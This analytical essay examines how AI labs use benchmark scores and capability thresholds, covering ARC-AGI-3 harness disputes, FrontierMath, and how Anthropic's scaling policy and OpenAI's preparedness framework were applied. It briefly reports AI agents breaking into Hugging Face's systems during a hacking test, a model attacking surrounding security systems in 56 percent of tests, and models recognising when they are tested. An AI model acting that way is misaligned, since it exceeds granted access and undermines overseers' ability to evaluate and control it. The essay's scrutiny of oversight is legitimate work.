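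OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The finding casts doubt on existing explanations of earlier failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and concluded that the models could solve a level without learning the game. A model that loses its reasoning after each move may fail in this way even if it is good at learning. But lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Sol still scored below the average tester when it kept its reasoning between moves.

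OpenAI also had a competitive reason to look into this. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2 percent, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported Sol's 38.3 percent as beating it. That comparison was unsound because the Opus 5 score came from the semi-private games under ARC Prize's harness, and the Sol score from the public games under OpenAI's.

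Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he still rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but would allow general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer could use. He said ARC Prize had had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, especially with compaction. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings might make comparisons less fair, but he thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs.

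### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways and published the results on the day OpenAI released it. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The main results for OpenAI's two models are:

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
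| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings on | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although both the model and the harness differed. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, a gain of 55 points. Even ARC Prize's *Results* makes this mistake easy, because it lists Sol at 7.78 percent and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in the same column without naming the harness.

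The other 37 points can't simply be credited to the harness, because Sol would have benefited from better memory too. OpenAI's settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they had done the same on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22 percent, and Astra's lead with the adapter would be about 77 points. This is a rough guess, partly because ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set of games is harder. The public games are easier according to the paper, but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy.

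With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with the standard harness, Astra surprisingly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent). This is probably because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. If so, low effort hurt Astra's score by moving some of that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness discarded.

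TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games in July with similar settings, so memory alone doesn't produce a near-perfect score; the model also has to be good enough to use what it remembers.

The choice of harness can also change which company can claim first place. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2 percent, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3 percent. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, which must also come from an adapter run if Faisal's figure of 81.2 percent is right.

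### Equal conditions or normal conditions?

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so differences in score come from the models. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, without special arrangements from its maker. And everyone can read the notes a model writes, whereas the adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

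OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that a test should reflect how people use its models. OpenAI trains the models to retain their private reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A customer choosing a model would learn more from a test under those conditions. The adapter also made Astra about 3.7 times as fast on the games it solved both with and without it.

ARC Prize's original objection to harnesses barely applies to the adapter. ARC Prize worried about strategies that were written for particular games and failed on others. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and it helped Astra across all 55 semi-private ones.

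ARC Prize's testing policy also supports OpenAI's position, because it aims to put people and machines through the same procedure. Human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so a harness that erased a model's reasoning after every move put the model at a disadvantage. Writing good notes is a useful skill, but people didn't need it to play.

Still, if each company designs its own test conditions, customers can't easily tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or better memory management. Publishing both scores is sensible as long as each is always labeled with its test conditions, though OpenAI's launch page led with 99.9 percent.

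### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI influenced the rules of the test. In the spring, ARC Prize refused to use a harness for official scores, but by September it was reporting results with a provider's own memory features. OpenAI's study came out between those two points, and Chollet publicly accepted its main point. ARC Prize might have made the change anyway, since *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside companies' models. But OpenAI at least supplied the evidence for the change and probably sped it up.

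This process was much healthier than the one behind China's *Doing Business* ranking. OpenAI argued in public, and ARC Prize published both the old and new scores, along with replays of the games. OpenAI's rivals can also use the new option. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8 percent under the standard harness to 97.5 percent with an adapter.

ARC Prize kept some discretion. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in its table cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. If ARC Prize had strictly enforced the cap, Astra would have had neither of its headline scores. ARC Prize has announced that its donors include AI labs. Under the policy, donors get no influence over testing and no special access to private games. An outside panel of three academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

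None of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra for ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 55-point gain under the standard harness could come from general improvement or from practice on thousands of invented games in the same style. The private games make memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out such practice. Astra's nearly flat score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is only a weak reason to suspect it, because that index may not measure the ability to learn a new game. Better evidence would be Astra's results on unfamiliar games from a designer whose test no lab had heard of.

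OpenAI chose which score to advertise. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's launch post gave 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches Astra's adapter score at maximum reasoning effort. The published version used a slightly higher score from a lower effort setting. Picking the best of six close results adds only about a point, much less than the choice of harness does.

### Why a perfect score isn't proof of AGI

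ARC Prize, which ran the ARC-AGI-3 test, had said from the start that saturating it would not prove a system was AGI. It repeated this when Astra came close, and so declined to support the "AGI era" remark that OpenAI's president made at the launch. It pointed out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

However, Astra beat people on the test's measure of efficiency. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

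The result depends on which resource the test counts. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions, and calls this an "opinionated decision". The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. A person was roughly 20 times cheaper, so a definition based on cost would have put Astra far behind the human testers.

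Chollet's test for AGI is more demanding. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize can therefore keep replacing its benchmarks without contradicting itself. This test also means that no single score can show that AGI has arrived, and that the verdict depends on how hard people look for new tasks. If they find none, AI may have caught up, or they may only have run out of ideas.

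After testing Astra, ARC Prize said it was considering how to measure open-ended innovation and self-improving AI. It now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, according to Faisal. Each new version restores the performance gap between people and machines, partly because the designers choose tasks that current models fail.

### When a lab pays for the questions

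FrontierMath, the maths benchmark that OpenAI also featured in Astra's launch, raises the question of influence more directly because OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create it and received most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's role. It added an acknowledgement on December 20, the same day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI would get them. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

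Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, and a lab that kept it could still benefit from having the problems, for example by using them to decide which of several models to develop further. The separate set is a better safeguard because Epoch can use it to check OpenAI's results.

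Suppose a lab has the answers to 30 of 50 problems and solves 49. It must have solved at least 19 of the 20 whose answers it didn't have, so access to the answers can't explain its score. If it solves only 12 or 13, as o3's 25 percent would imply, all of them could come from the 30. Access to the answers therefore made o3's early result much harder to interpret than a nearly perfect score would be on a test that includes held-out problems.

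Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, and the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced in December, and Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the low score didn't show that OpenAI had cheated.

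## Do capability thresholds change training and safety reports?

A high score on FrontierMath helps a lab sell its model, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can oblige the lab to delay the model or pay for more security. A lab may therefore prefer to stay just below a capability threshold. It has several ways to do this, because it usually runs the tests, interprets the results and controls the document that defines the threshold.

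### How the if-then rule works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company made conditional promises to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would make the model harder to steal and misuse.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold for ordinary safeguards to be appropriate, or if it had passed the threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly but has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

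The effect of a capability threshold depends heavily on whether a lab adds safeguards only once it is convinced that its model has crossed the threshold, or whenever it cannot rule out a crossing. If tests leave the lab thinking there is a 40 percent chance of a crossing, it will carry on as before under the first rule and add safeguards under the second.

### What the biology threshold produced

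The best-documented success concerns chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it reviewed the earlier versions. It had intended the policy to be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it concluded that this had worked. To meet its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, its engineers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

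This is a company's flattering account of its own policy, but it includes a written standard, technology built to meet it and a date. That makes the policy more like the borrowing exemption for Chicago's market makers than like a slogan. It is harder to know what would have happened without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since added similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as a further success, but it could also mean that several labs saw the same danger and would have built much the same filters without any policy. The threshold probably affected timing most, since Anthropic had to have the filters ready before it could launch the models that needed them.

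Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in the same month it had to meet it. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), a revision on May 14, 2025 altered a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that group, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the change minor, and the rest of the standard stayed in force.

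A safeguard that is in place can also lapse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second overall risk assessment, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had previously missed. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk, though only to "low".

The thresholds were less useful for determining whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would be a clear public event that persuaded other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added the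 safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for persuading others to act.

### How the threshold for AI research moved

Anthropic's other important threshold is about AI that speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, which then help more, all the other dangers could arrive quickly. The company has changed this threshold more than once:

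| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: a model dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that "progress" means the abilities of AI systems and not the productivity of researchers |
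| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of progress doubling. If labs ordinarily use three times as much computing each year, and use it three times as efficiently, effective computing grows ninefold a year. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase, so progress has doubled if that increase happens in one year.

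The result depends heavily on the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4, released in July, requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If that fastest rate were a 12-fold increase a year, the bar would rise from an 81-fold to a 144-fold increase a year. But version 3.4 requires less proof, because Anthropic can declare a crossing when it only expects the doubling, and automation need only be a plausible cause.

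The largest change came in February, when Anthropic dropped its AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, it had decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

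Anthropic had a reasonable answer to the suspicion this raises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. Version 3.0 went further and required regular Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's publicly released models. Much of the reporting that crossing the threshold would have required therefore became routine. But Anthropic no longer promises to explain at the research threshold how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, as the old rule required.

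### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 also removed the implied promise that Anthropic would stop developing models if it couldn't make them safe. The company argued that a pause by one lab could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also doubted that it could meet its most demanding standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that redefining the higher levels to make them easy to reach would defeat their purpose. Instead, it made one list of things it would do regardless of its rivals and another of things the whole industry ought to do.

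Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports this as part of the company's own case for the change. Such a rule can make safety reports less accurate without changing the models, much as the star ratings made NHS waiting lists less accurate.

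Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a believable signal to governments, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a launch probably wouldn't be. They became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest policy to a promise they doubted the company would keep.

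They also point out that Anthropic weakened future protections but none of its existing ones. For instance, security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then, and Williams and Freund worry that some of them will copy the weaker promises without the additional reporting.

### When the tests ran out

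The first versions of the policy measured a model's independence partly with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model that passes nearly all of these has shown only that it can finish a day's work, but the AI R&D-4 threshold concerned replacing a researcher entirely.

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the company's evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

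The survey was worth doing because people who use a model every day know things about it that tests miss. But it had only 16 respondents. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and they had all given the same answer, about 17 percent of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The respondents also work together and depend on the company's success. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the survey, whereas another lab or a university can usually rerun a coding test. At about the time the answer began to matter most, the tests saturated and the evidence in the safety report became harder to check.

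### A bend in the index

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic added a statistical measure. It was based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who have taken different tests. In the version set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

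P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, the formula is the same as the one behind Arena's ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A model of ability 1 should then score 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 12 percent on one of difficulty 3. The estimated abilities and difficulties are the ones that best fit all the published scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

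This partly solves saturation. When a model's ability rises from 5 to 6, its score on the easier benchmark rises only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent, but its score on the harder one rises from 88 to 95 percent, so the index still rises. The index works only as long as people keep adding hard benchmarks, and any inflated scores on the benchmarks it combines inflate the index too.

Anthropic then compared how fast its models had been climbing the index before and after a bend in the line. The slope ratio is:

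slope ratio = points gained per year after the bend / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled. The result can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the bend. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, and the models score 100, 106, 110 and 124. If the analyst puts the bend at the third model, progress rises from 10 points a year to 28, and the ratio of 2.8 is well over the threshold. With the bend at the second model, lines fitted to the same scores rise by 12 points a year and then 18, and the ratio of 1.5 is well under it.

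Anthropic reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Nearly all of that range is above 2, so Mythos Preview seemed to have crossed the threshold based on the ratios alone. Anthropic decided that it hadn't, because it attributed the faster progress to discoveries by its human researchers rather than to help from AI.

That reason is relevant because the threshold exists because automated research could keep accelerating itself, whereas a human discovery might speed up progress once and then stop. Readers can't tell the two apart from a slope. But the evidence for the human explanation is Anthropic's knowledge of its own research, much of which it keeps secret, so readers have to trust the company on the deciding point.

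Faster researchers also don't necessarily mean faster progress, a caveat included in the policy itself. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project still takes six and a quarter weeks, which is only 1.6 times as fast. This is a good reason not to infer from staff reports of higher productivity that the threshold has been crossed. But it doesn't explain a change in how fast the models' abilities improve, because the index measures that progress directly.

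### From "low" risk to a crossing

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. The company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post on the report.

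METR reviewed this report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In October it assessed the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may do so more than the company believes.

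If risk is low because a model's ability is limited, then the risk assessment depends mostly on the lab's judgement of that ability. METR examined that judgement on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential material from the review, and METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material.

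Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It was about to sell shares to the public, and an earlier draft of its prospectus had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that an amendment filed on November 10 replaced this warning with a determination that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The day before, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the July wording allows for expected as well as observed progress.

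METR's review may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to make the announcement, since the company would have seen the review before publication. But Anthropic had already warned that its models were likely to cross a capability threshold. It also had to consider investors, because a company selling shares has good reason not to understate a risk in its prospectus.

The change in the rules may have mattered too. In February, when declaring a crossing would have committed Anthropic to making an affirmative case, it found the evidence difficult to judge and decided against declaring one. In November, when a declaration required less of Anthropic, it declared a crossing based on a forecast. The old rule may have discouraged honest declarations, but Anthropic's models had also become much better in those nine months, which could also explain the different decision. The new threshold is harder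 to meet than AI R&D-4 was, so the lighter requirements can't be the whole explanation.

### What OpenAI did when Astra came near "Critical"

None of this shows that a threshold changed how a lab trained a model. The most direct evidence on that question comes from OpenAI in August 2026.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, as of the night before, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements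 and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

The shift in computing over the following week, a 59.2 percent fall for Astra-class models and a 17.2 percent rise for others that offset about 85 percent of it, implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the training work that OpenAI analysed. With the total before August 7 set at 100, the change looks roughly like this:

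| | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2 percent, and OpenAI says its researchers described finding other uses for computing they could no longer devote to Astra. The restriction did roughly what it was supposed to do, because the framework requires safeguards for a dangerous model and doesn't require the lab to do less research. That will disappoint anyone who hoped a dangerous-capability threshold would slow a lab down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures come from a company that wanted the restriction to work.

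It is hard to say how much of the fall the threshold caused, because OpenAI also introduced security measures in July, including the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It introduced them after a hacking test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service its training relied on, then restored it with heavy restrictions, so August 7 came during a disruption unrelated to the Critical level.

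The period before August 7 was also unusual because more than half of the computing in Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. If those tests happened to finish around August 7, Astra's share would have fallen by half or more even without a threshold. A single week is also too short to show whether the computing went back to Astra once its new environments were ready. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move.

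A better way to isolate the threshold's effect is to compare the rules OpenAI applied to different models. After the break-in, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, for Astra alone, it extended this to all tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties the extra requirement to the finding about Astra's hacking ability. The company would surely have tightened its monitoring that summer anyway, but the extra requirement for Astra seems to have come from the threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers.

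OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. The company attributed its caution that month to the break-in and Astra's possible Critical status. It never separated their effects, but both probably contributed to the delay.

### Did OpenAI bend the definition?

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the usual test of whether models can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked. Its staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control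 of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI could have argued that Astra didn't meet the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems, because the examples OpenAI published cover only a handful of targets. It applied the label anyway, which counts against the simple prediction that labs will always interpret a threshold in the way that burdens them least. However, the label may have burdened OpenAI less than it appears to, because it also showed customers how capable Astra was and didn't stop the launch. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented it as the company's first Critical model.

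OpenAI could do this because its framework allows a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, points out that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical thresholds. So in August, OpenAI was deciding what the rule required while applying it, and its leaders had the final say on whether the company had done enough.

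The safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Sol attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements in how OpenAI trained the model as well as in how it guarded it. However, OpenAI designed both tests, and an outside group's version would serve as an audit test. The embarrassing break-in also contributed at least as much to the second improvement as the framework did.

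### Safeguards or new wording?

OpenAI began to rewrite its framework as soon as a model reached the framework's top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the work was under way and that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. The rewrite could have an innocent explanation, since people who write about dangers three years ahead will get some of them wrong. The order of events can help show whether a lab is correcting such mistakes or changing its rules for convenience. OpenAI applied the old definition to Astra and announced the label before it had a new definition. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 before declaring that any model had crossed it, which looks worse, even though it explained its reasons at length.

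In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the lab to act as though it had crossed. OpenAI's response to the break-in fits the second prediction well, because its strictest measures in July did not depend on a threshold. Anthropic's handling of AI R&D-4 fits the first less neatly, since the company kept much of the reporting. On this view, thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people applying them. He would still like labs to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that labs set aside whenever it is inconvenient.

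Both labs have been moving toward rules that apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover every model it has released to the public. A lab that has to report either way gains less by denying that a model has crossed a threshold, which should make its reports more honest. But it also no longer has a fixed point at which it had promised to act differently.

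Anthropic's crossing of the research threshold in November shows that reaching it may now change little. Version 3.4 of the company's policy lists what it plans to do at that point: ambitious security projects, central records of all important AI development, systematic checks on how Claude behaves, and a Risk Report reviewed by at least one outside party. The list doesn't include slowing down. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and METR was already reviewing its reports before the crossing.

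Another item was for Anthropic to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with public bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have lost, so it was a better target than "launch a project". But it became a public goal in February, and Anthropic would have been working toward it whether or not it ever declared that its research had doubled in speed.

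## Do laws and outside scorecards change what labs disclose?

Labs can rewrite the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but only legislators and regulators can change those set by law. Laws covering the most advanced AI models mostly base their thresholds on the amount of computing used in training. This is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a lab can estimate it in advance, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence.

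### Where the laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to check directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) qualifies. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers.

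The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply these rules. They also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. The draft threshold was 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after a public consultation, explaining that the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial researchers. Models between the two figures therefore no longer normally count as general-purpose.

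California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher line and add a revenue test:

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No revenue test | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
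| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The California and New York laws both count the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each company choose its own capability thresholds. Under the New York law, a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

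The first version of New York's law used the cost of computing to decide which developers it covered. Lawmakers agreed to replace this with the revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Under the revenue test, a start-up that raises $2 billion and trains an enormous model before selling anything avoids most of the duties. It still has to publish a basic report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

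The penalties also differ greatly. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

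Much of what the American laws require was already common practice. New York's legislators acknowledged in the bill that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily, though they found the information inconsistent. A system card can satisfy the new reporting requirement, so a lab that already publishes one may have little to add. The existence of a framework or system card in 2027 will therefore be poor evidence that the law produced it. New York also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Labs rarely publish such information, so these summaries would be better evidence of the law's effect. However, the law exempts them from public records requests, so any new information may reach only officials.

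### How a lab counts its operations

For many language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The formula includes a 6 because, for each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

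Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is 10 percent below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company then has the model generate 6 trillion tokens of practice answers, picks the best 1 trillion and trains on those. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so the 6 trillion tokens require 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Training on the best ones takes another 0.6 × 10^24.

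| What the company counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Original training, plus writing and training on the answers it kept | 9.8 × 10^24 |
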